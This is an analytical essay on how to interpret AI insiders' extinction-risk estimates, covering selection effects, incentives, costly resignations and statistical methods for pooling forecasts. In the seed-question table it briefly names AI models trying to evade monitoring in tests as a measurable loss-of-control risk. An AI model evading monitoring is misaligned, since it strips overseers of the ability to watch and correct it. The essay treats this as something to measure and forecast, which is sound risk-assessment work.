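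In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor extend the argument to AI researchers in general. Many enter the field because they believe AI can change the world, which gives them reason to think it could change it for the worse. Forecasting may also attract worried people, since its community overlaps with groups concerned about existential risk. No one has measured the size of either effect, but the superforecasters' low estimates in the 2022 tournament suggest that the second is not overwhelming.

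Selection has the opposite effect on teams that make AI more capable. People who consider the work reckless avoid those jobs or leave them, so the average estimate among those who remain is too low. A company could measure these selection effects by asking recruits for an estimate in their first week and again every year, but none appears to have published such figures. For now, alarm from someone on a capability team is somewhat better evidence than equal alarm from someone on a safety team, because it is less expected from a person in that job. Coxon's background in pretraining therefore gives his warning a little more weight, though he didn't give a number.

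Worried insiders are also almost certainly overrepresented among those the public hears from, because an insider who expects things to go well is seldom news. As an invented example, suppose a company has 1,000 employees, 200 of whom put the risk at 10% or more. If one in 20 of these worried employees speaks publicly and one in 200 of the others does, the public hears from ten worried people and four unworried ones. Worried employees are then 71% of those who speak publicly, though they are only 20% of the staff.

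A listener can correct for selection by using the speaker's group to decide what estimate should leave the listener's own unchanged. Among safety leaders, 10% is an unremarkable estimate, and it would fall in roughly the lowest quarter of answers to the broader question they were asked. If the head of an alignment team gives that figure, the listener therefore has no more reason for alarm than the existence of such teams already provided.

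### Incentives to speak and to stay quiet

Critics explain high estimates less charitably, as marketing aimed at investors and legislators. Shendruk thinks it's safe to assume that someone profits when insiders warn of extinction. She adds that the warnings distract people from harms already happening, such as a scam that used deepfakes of the Canadian prime minister to take nearly $1 million from an 86-year-old woman.

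The surveys don't show lower estimates among people with nothing to sell, which we would expect to see if marketing produced the estimates. AI Impacts found medians of at least 5% among both academics and industry researchers, and Field's industry respondents were slightly more inclined than the academics to call catastrophic risks overstated. Hinton gave his 10% to 20% after leaving Google. But this is only indirect evidence about the companies critics have in mind, because most industry researchers don't work for Anthropic or OpenAI.

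The charge is more plausible as an account of how companies use sincere employees. An executive who doesn't share an alignment researcher's fears may still be happy for the public to hear them. People would then hear more warnings, without any change in what insiders believe. If the separate complaint about distraction is correct, newspapers should give more space to fraud and deepfakes, but that doesn't change the risk of extinction.

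Insiders also have incentives to stay silent. A statement that a product may kill people can be cited in a later lawsuit, and it can upset customers and colleagues. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit documents allowed the company to cancel the vested shares of departing employees who refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, expecting to lose about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI withdrew the terms after journalists exposed them, and he kept the shares. Hinton said in 2023 that he had left Google so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company.

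These pressures keep some warnings from being heard, and may also lead people to persuade themselves that a well-paid job is harmless. Nobody knows how strong the pressures are, because people who stay quiet leave no record. An anonymous survey of everyone at the leading laboratories would help a great deal. LEAP isn't a substitute, since only 20 of its members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia when it began.

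Social pressure could push estimates up or down. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that a high p(doom) has become a way for people who work on AI safety to show identity and commitment. On a team racing to finish a model, talking about extinction is presumably unpopular. The first claim is partly testable, because people who exaggerate for show have less reason to do so anonymously. The 59 safety leaders' answers were published without names, and their median of 25% is no lower than the figures most insiders give in public. The questions differ, but the comparison gives no sign that public estimates are exaggerated for show.

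A community can also change what its members sincerely believe, and an anonymous survey would not reveal that. One critic of the summit survey complained that the organizers had invited people partly for their shared outlook, circulated essays arguing for certain priorities, and then asked what everyone thought. An organizer replied that recent reading had probably influenced some attendees, but that many would have thought about these questions before the survey. Months of paid argument in the 2022 tournament changed few minds, which gives the organizer some support. If group pressure matters, it must therefore work over years or mainly by affecting who joins.

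### What a resignation shows

People take notice when an insider gives something up, because talking requires no sacrifice. Economists call an act a *costly signal* if it would require too great a sacrifice from someone who did not mean it. Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, and Kokotajlo was ready to lose most of what he owned. If 5% of sincerely alarmed employees would make such a sacrifice, and 0.1% of people pretending to be alarmed would, then the sacrifice is evidence that favors sincerity by 50 to 1.

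It is hard to know from outside how much someone gives up by resigning in protest. They may gain fame, a book contract or a job at a safety organization, and may hold shares in another AI company, as Coxon does. It is also hard to infer someone's exact probability from the sacrifice. A 10% chance of dying within the decade reduces the expected value of a block of shares by only about a tenth, and a 3% chance by even less, so people at 10% and at 3% have almost the same financial reason to stay. Whether they leave depends more on conscience and on how much they need the income.

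An insider's sincerity does not make their estimate accurate. In October 1844, followers of the American preacher William Miller left their crops in the fields because they expected Christ to return on the 22nd. Their sacrifice showed that they were sincere, but it was no evidence about the date, because they would have made it whether or not the calculation behind the date was correct.

The same test applies to AI. Suppose that 3 in every 1,000 employees would resign in alarm in a world where advanced AI is very dangerous, and 2 in every 1,000 in a world where it is fairly safe. Among 3,000 employees, at least one such resignation is almost certain in either world (99.99% in the dangerous one, 99.75% in the safe one), so news that somebody has resigned should hardly change a listener's estimate. Knowing the number of resignations would help a little. Nine, the number expected in the dangerous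 world, would favor that world by about 2 to 1 over the safe one, where six would be expected.

Resignations would be better evidence if they depended closely on what employees had seen, for instance if people with access to an alarming test result left much more often than colleagues without it. Outsiders rarely have the information to make that comparison. If someone who leaves describes the test result, other researchers can examine it, and the value of that description does not depend on how many shares the person gave up.

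## Combining many estimates into one

The insiders the public hears from are a small and unusual group, so a listener may want to combine many people's estimates, which forecasters call *pooling*. Pooling usually improves accuracy, but when the event is rare, different ways of pooling the same estimates can give very different answers.

### Why averaging helps

Suppose 20 people guess the weight of a parcel. Some guess too high and some too low, so many of their errors cancel in the average. If the errors are independent and have a typical size of s, the average of n guesses has a typical error of s ÷ √n. With 20 guesses, that is less than a quarter of one person's typical error. But if everyone weighs the parcel on the same faulty scale, which adds half a kilogram, the average will be half a kilogram too heavy however many people take part. The experts who greatly overestimated the failure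 rate of embedded chips before 2000 shared an error of this kind, so averaging their projections would not have brought them close to the truth.

Averaging probabilities also guarantees a Brier score, where lower is better, that is no worse than the average of the forecasters' own scores. If two people give an event 20% and 60% and it happens, they score 0.64 and 0.16, which averages 0.40, while the average forecast of 40% scores 0.36. The average forecast can still score worse than the best individual forecast, as it does here.

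*Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) compares averaging experts' estimates with trusting one expert at random. The benchmark is how much someone with all the experts' information could improve on an uninformed guess. If each expert's evidence adds less when more is already known, then with five experts, trusting one at random guarantees 20% of that improvement and averaging guarantees about 34%. Without some condition like this, no method guarantees any improvement. For example, suppose two people each see a different coin toss, and the question is whether the tosses match. Each can only say 50%, so the average is also 50%, although together they know the answer.

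The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, in the 2022 tournament, taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation over individual forecasts. In a bell-shaped distribution, that gain would lift a typical forecaster above about 84% of the field. Superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate, so combining forecasts helped far more than choosing the right group would have. Combining could not remove errors the groups shared, such as their low estimates for AI's Olympiad result.

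### Three answers from the same five estimates

Suppose five people put the chance of the same catastrophe at 0.01%, 0.4%, 3%, 10% and 25%. These figures are illustrative, but they cover about the same range as the public estimates from LeCun to Amodei. Pooling the real estimates would be a mistake, because they concern different outcomes and dates. A listener could combine the five figures by taking the mean, the median or the geometric mean of odds. The third method converts each probability to odds, multiplies the five odds, takes the fifth root and converts the result back to a probability, which is equivalent to averaging the log odds.

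| Method | All five | Without the 0.01% | Without the 25% | With a second person at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.7% | 9.6% | 3.4% | 6.4% |
| Median | 3% | 6.5% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.3% | 4.4% | 0.6% | 0.6% |

The mean depends mostly on the highest estimates. The person at 25% contributes about two-thirds of the 7.7%, and the person at 0.01% could switch to one in a billion without visibly changing the mean. The same switch would cut the geometric mean of odds from 1.3% to 0.14%, and an answer of exactly 0 would reduce it to 0. Forecasters do sometimes answer 0, so anyone who uses the geometric mean of odds has to decide how to handle those answers.

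Each method suits a different belief about the forecasters. The mean is right if the listener thinks one of the five has the correct probability and each is equally likely to be that person. The geometric mean of odds is suitable if the listener thinks all five are estimating the same risk and each is as likely to put the odds ten times too high as ten times too low. The geometric mean also gives the same answer whether new evidence arrives before or after pooling. If the evidence doubles everyone's odds, the geometric mean rises to 2.6% either way. The mean becomes 13.0% if the five people update first, but 14.3% if the listener pools their old estimates and then updates.

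The median is right if about half of the people are too high and half too low. One wild answer can't distort it much. If the person who said 25% had said 99%, the median would still be 3%. But it ignores how far away the other estimates are, and in a small group it can change a lot when one person joins or leaves. Surveys usually report medians, which is partly why the AI authors' answer is reported as 5% rather than their mean of 16.2%.

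The choice of averaging method matters much less for ordinary events. If five people give a candidate a 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 80% chance of winning, the mean is 52%, the median is 50% and the geometric mean of odds gives 53%. The averages are close because equal steps in probability are almost equal steps in log odds near the middle of the scale. This isn't true near zero, where going from 0.01% to 1% adds only about one percentage point but multiplies the odds by about 100.

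The mean is arguably the best choice when the listener has to decide whether to act, because even a modest chance that the person at 25% is right accounts for much of the expected loss. But anyone can raise the mean by naming a large number, so a sensible precaution is to calculate all three and see whether the decision changes. For the original five people, every method gives more than the 1% that would justify a long halt in the earlier illustration. With a second skeptic in the group, the geometric mean of odds no longer exceeds 1%.

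### Extremizing

Pooled estimates are often too close to 50%. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron et al., 2014) gives two explanations. The first is that probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. A person who should say 2% can err upward by a long way but downward by only two points, so random errors pull the mean towards 50%. This doesn't affect the median or, arguably, the mean of the log odds. The second explanation applies to all three measures. Each forecaster knows that they have seen only part of the evidence and so stays closer to 50%, but the group as a whole has seen more.

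Suppose five people start from even odds, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that moves them to 60%. Each piece multiplies the odds by 1.5. Someone who had all five pieces would multiply the odds by 1.5 five times and reach 88%, although the average of the five forecasts is 60%.

*Extremizing* corrects for this by pushing the pooled estimate further from 50%, usually by raising the pooled odds to a power greater than 1. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) developed a formula of this type in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, and it outperformed several widely used methods on data from more than 1,300 experts forecasting 69 geopolitical events. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, a forum post, raises the concern that whoever does the pooling gets to choose the power. This choice has a large effect on small probabilities. Raising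 the odds to the power 1.5 lowers the worked example's 1.3% to 0.16%, and squaring them lowers it to 0.02%.

But 50% is often the wrong place to push from. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, give the example of Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10% of days. There, a forecast of 40% is bolder than one of 30%, even though it is closer to 50%. Forecasters who hold separate evidence and all say 30% should lead a listener to a figure above 30%. On the log-odds scale, the corrected rule is:

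new log odds = starting log odds + a × (pooled log odds − starting log odds)

The starting point is the probability everyone would have given before seeing their own evidence, and a is the strength of the push. The table applies the rule to the pooled 1.3%, with a = 1.5.

| Starting point | Extremized estimate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.16% |
| 5% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 4.8% |

The same five forecasts can therefore justify a figure well below or well above 1.3%. Unlike rain in Phoenix, AI extinction has no starting point that anyone can look up. People disagree about the reference class, so they can't agree even on whether to push the figure up or down.

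### A hundred insiders with the same arguments

Extremizing also requires forecasters to know different things. A model from Lichtendahl and colleagues shows why, and can be applied to two analysts estimating the chance that a loan will default. Each starts from 50% and looks at two past loans. The analyst who sees two defaults says 75%, and the analyst who sees one default and one repayment says 50%, so their average is 62.5%. If they looked at four different loans, three of the four defaulted and the right estimate is 67%, further from 50% than the average. If they both looked at one of the defaulted loans, there were only three loans, two of which defaulted, and the right estimate is 60%, so the listener should move the average back towards 50%. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* likewise finds that the best amount of extremizing depends on how much the forecasters'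 information overlaps.

AI insiders at one company share offices, friends, internal test results and most of their arguments, and much of what persuades them is also public. Their information probably overlaps much more than that of 1,300 people following foreign news, so there is little reason to push their average closer to 0% or 100%.

Shared errors also limit how much a large group can add. If each person's error has variance s² and any two people's errors have correlation r, the variance of the average is s² × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n. This is the variance that a smaller number of independent people would produce:

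equivalent independent people = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

For 100 insiders with a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives 100 ÷ 50.5, or about two independent estimates. Five insiders already count as 1.7, and no number of them can count as more than 1 ÷ r, which is two. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, established that, in general, dependent sources are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

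A listener should therefore look for estimates from varied sources before looking for more estimates. If errors have a correlation of 0.8 within a company and 0.4 between companies, two people from different companies provide as much information as about 1.4 independent people. Under the same assumptions, 100 people from one company provide only as much as about 1.25. If the errors of 100 insiders have a correlation of 0.5, an equally capable person whose errors are unrelated to theirs should get about a third of the total weight.

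Nobody has measured how correlated AI insiders' errors are, and 0.5 may be too high. Kevin Wilson and Malcolm Farrow found few strong correlations between experts' errors in older panels from other fields. But those experts answered questions with known answers, which had given them a chance to discover their mistakes independently. Agreement alone doesn't prove that errors are correlated, because people also agree when the evidence is clear. A listener can at least ask what evidence each person has that the others lack.

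### Weighting experts by tested performance

All the methods so far give each person an equal say. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, developed a way of giving more weight to people who do better on a test. It is known as the classical model, and Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, describe the steps:

1. Analysts write the questions they want answered and add about ten *seed questions* from the same field. The experts don't know the answers to these, but the analysts already do or soon will.
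2. For every question, each expert gives a middle estimate and a range that they think has a 90% chance of containing the true value.
3. The analysts score calibration by working out how often a perfectly calibrated expert would do this badly through bad luck. On ten questions, such an expert would have three or more true values outside their ranges 7% of the time, and five or more only 0.2% of the time.
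4. They score information by how narrow the ranges are. A range of 5% to 10% is more informative than one of 3% to 90%.
5. They multiply the two scores to get each expert's weight, and give no weight to anyone whose calibration is below a cutoff. Calibration scores differ by factors of thousands or more and information scores by only about three, so nobody can make up for poor calibration by sounding precise.
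6. They combine the experts' answers using these weights, then score the combination on the seed questions too.

In a study of invasive species in the Great Lakes, nine experts answered 13 seed questions on matters such as the year's commercial fish catch, which the government had not yet published. The best calibration score was 0.45 and the worst was about one in a billion, though all nine were established specialists. Only two experts received any weight, and their combined estimate scored 0.93, compared with 0.04 for an equal-weight average of all nine.

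Poor calibration was common. Across 33 studies, only 87 of 320 experts scored above 0.05 for calibration, the conventional level below which statisticians would reject the claim that an expert's ranges were accurate. Peer ratings are no substitute for a test. A review of six panels found that they matched experts' experience and publications but not their performance. AI insiders' respect for a colleague may likewise reveal little about how good the colleague's forecasts are.

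### Do the weights work on new questions?

Weights calculated from the seed questions naturally do well on those questions. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether they also work on other questions, and whether the scoring rewards experts for answering honestly. In 14 studies, Clemen left out one seed question at a time and predicted it using weights from the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in nine of the studies, which could easily be luck. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies, but not across a larger set of 40.

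Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, object that leaving out one question biases the test against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads, another gives it 20%, and the coin lands heads and tails equally often. The experts deserve equal weight, which makes their combined estimate 50%. If the analyst removes one tail from the record, the heads expert gets four times the other's weight, and the combined estimate gives tails only a 32% chance, even though the removed toss was a tail. Removing a head causes the opposite error.

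Colson and Cooke instead calculated the weights from 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the remaining 20%, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights did better in 26 of 33 studies, which would happen by chance about one time in 1,000. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the test to 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42. Cooke co-wrote both favorable papers, but the data are public.

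The advantage of performance weighting is less useful for catastrophe forecasts than it sounds. On the questions the analysts held back, the performance-weighted pools were slightly worse calibrated than the equal-weight pools, with average scores of 0.43 and 0.54 respectively. Their advantage came from narrower ranges. An engineer may gladly accept that trade-off, but someone hearing a forecast of extinction cares much more about accuracy than precision.

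Some experts are better than others, though Cooke and colleagues estimate that in about a fifth of panels the differences may be only noise, such as fatigue or an unlucky choice of questions. They tested other critics' suspicion that the differences are mostly noise by shuffling the answers randomly among the members of each panel, 1,000 times per study. If the differences were noise, the real panels should have looked like the shuffled ones. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration was higher than in 95% of its shuffled versions. Chance would produce two or three such studies.

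Individual weights can still be very unstable. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, eight experts received some weight in at least one split of the questions. For seven of them, the weight ranged from 0 to 1 depending on which questions the analysts used. Cooke and colleagues say their results support the method but not any specific set of weights.

### Seed questions for AI insiders

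Good seed questions closely resemble the question of interest. General-knowledge questions don't work, because experts do no better on them than other people, and the scores don't predict performance in the expert's own field. For AI insiders, analysts could write separate seed questions for each component of a catastrophe forecast:

| Component | Possible seed question | Wait for the answer |
|---|---|---|
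| Arrival of powerful AI | What will a rival company's next model score on a named test of AI research? | months |
| Loss of control | In what percentage of trials will a named model try to evade monitoring when outside testers run a fixed set of tasks? | weeks |
| Loss of control | By how much will a given training method reduce that percentage? | weeks |
| Society's response | In the next ten serious incidents that companies report, how many hours will staff typically take to stop the system? | perhaps a year |
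| Extinction after loss of control | none available | none |

The analysts would have to exclude questions about an insider's own employer, since the insider might already know the answer or be able to change it. They should also ask for ranges, not just best guesses. In the 49 studies, averaging the experts' middle estimates produced errors about 1.5 times as large as combining their full ranges with equal weights.

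High scores on such a test would be good evidence that an insider understands current models. They wouldn't establish that the insider's probability of extinction is reliable, because the last component has no seed questions and the questions about control concern systems much weaker than a superintelligence. Colson and Cooke say that expert judgment suits quantities people could measure in principle, such as the toxicity of a new substance in humans, but doesn't suit questions in fields without relevant measurements, such as how a god would behave. They add that predictive expertise may not exist where the outcome depends heavily on human behavior, as the response to a dangerous AI would. Wright, Bolger and Rowe, in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, conclude that experts often give invalid probabilities when they lack background data or feedback on past judgments.

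Someone whose 90% ranges are accurate may still be unable to tell a 0.1% risk from a 5% one, and testing that ability takes hundreds of questions about rare events. Weighting estimates by accuracy might also change the pooled estimate little, since short-range accuracy in the 2022 tournament was almost unrelated to estimates of long-range risk.

### When one insider should count for more than the pool

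Pooling estimates can hide evidence that only a few people have seen. Suppose 100 insiders put the risk at 2%, and one puts it at 20% because of a test result that only their team has seen. The median of all 101 estimates is 2%, and the geometric mean of their odds also gives about 2%. Now suppose the insider describes the result, and a listener judges it ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't. The listener should then multiply the odds behind the 2% by ten, which gives 17%. The other 100 insiders should also revise their estimates, which didn't account for the result.

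This is justified only if the listener knows what the result was and has good reason to think the others had not already allowed for it. Someone independent of the insider must also be able to check the result. If the insider says only that they have seen alarming things, the 20% should stay in the pool as one estimate among many.

Pooling a good estimate with a bad one can give a misleading result, as it would have for the space shuttle. The geometric mean of odds for the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 and the engineers' 1 in 100 is roughly 1 in 3,000. The shuttle flew 135 times and was lost twice, a rate of 1 in 68. The engineers who opposed the *Challenger* launch also had specific evidence, which their managers could have examined the night before without deciding whose overall estimate to trust.

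AI insiders often can't publish their evidence because it concerns an unreleased model. The next best option is to show it to an outside evaluator, as Anthropic did with METR, though because of redactions, readers still had to take part of METR's conclusion on trust. That conclusion deserves more weight than an insider's unexplained number, but less than a result that researchers at a rival company have reproduced.
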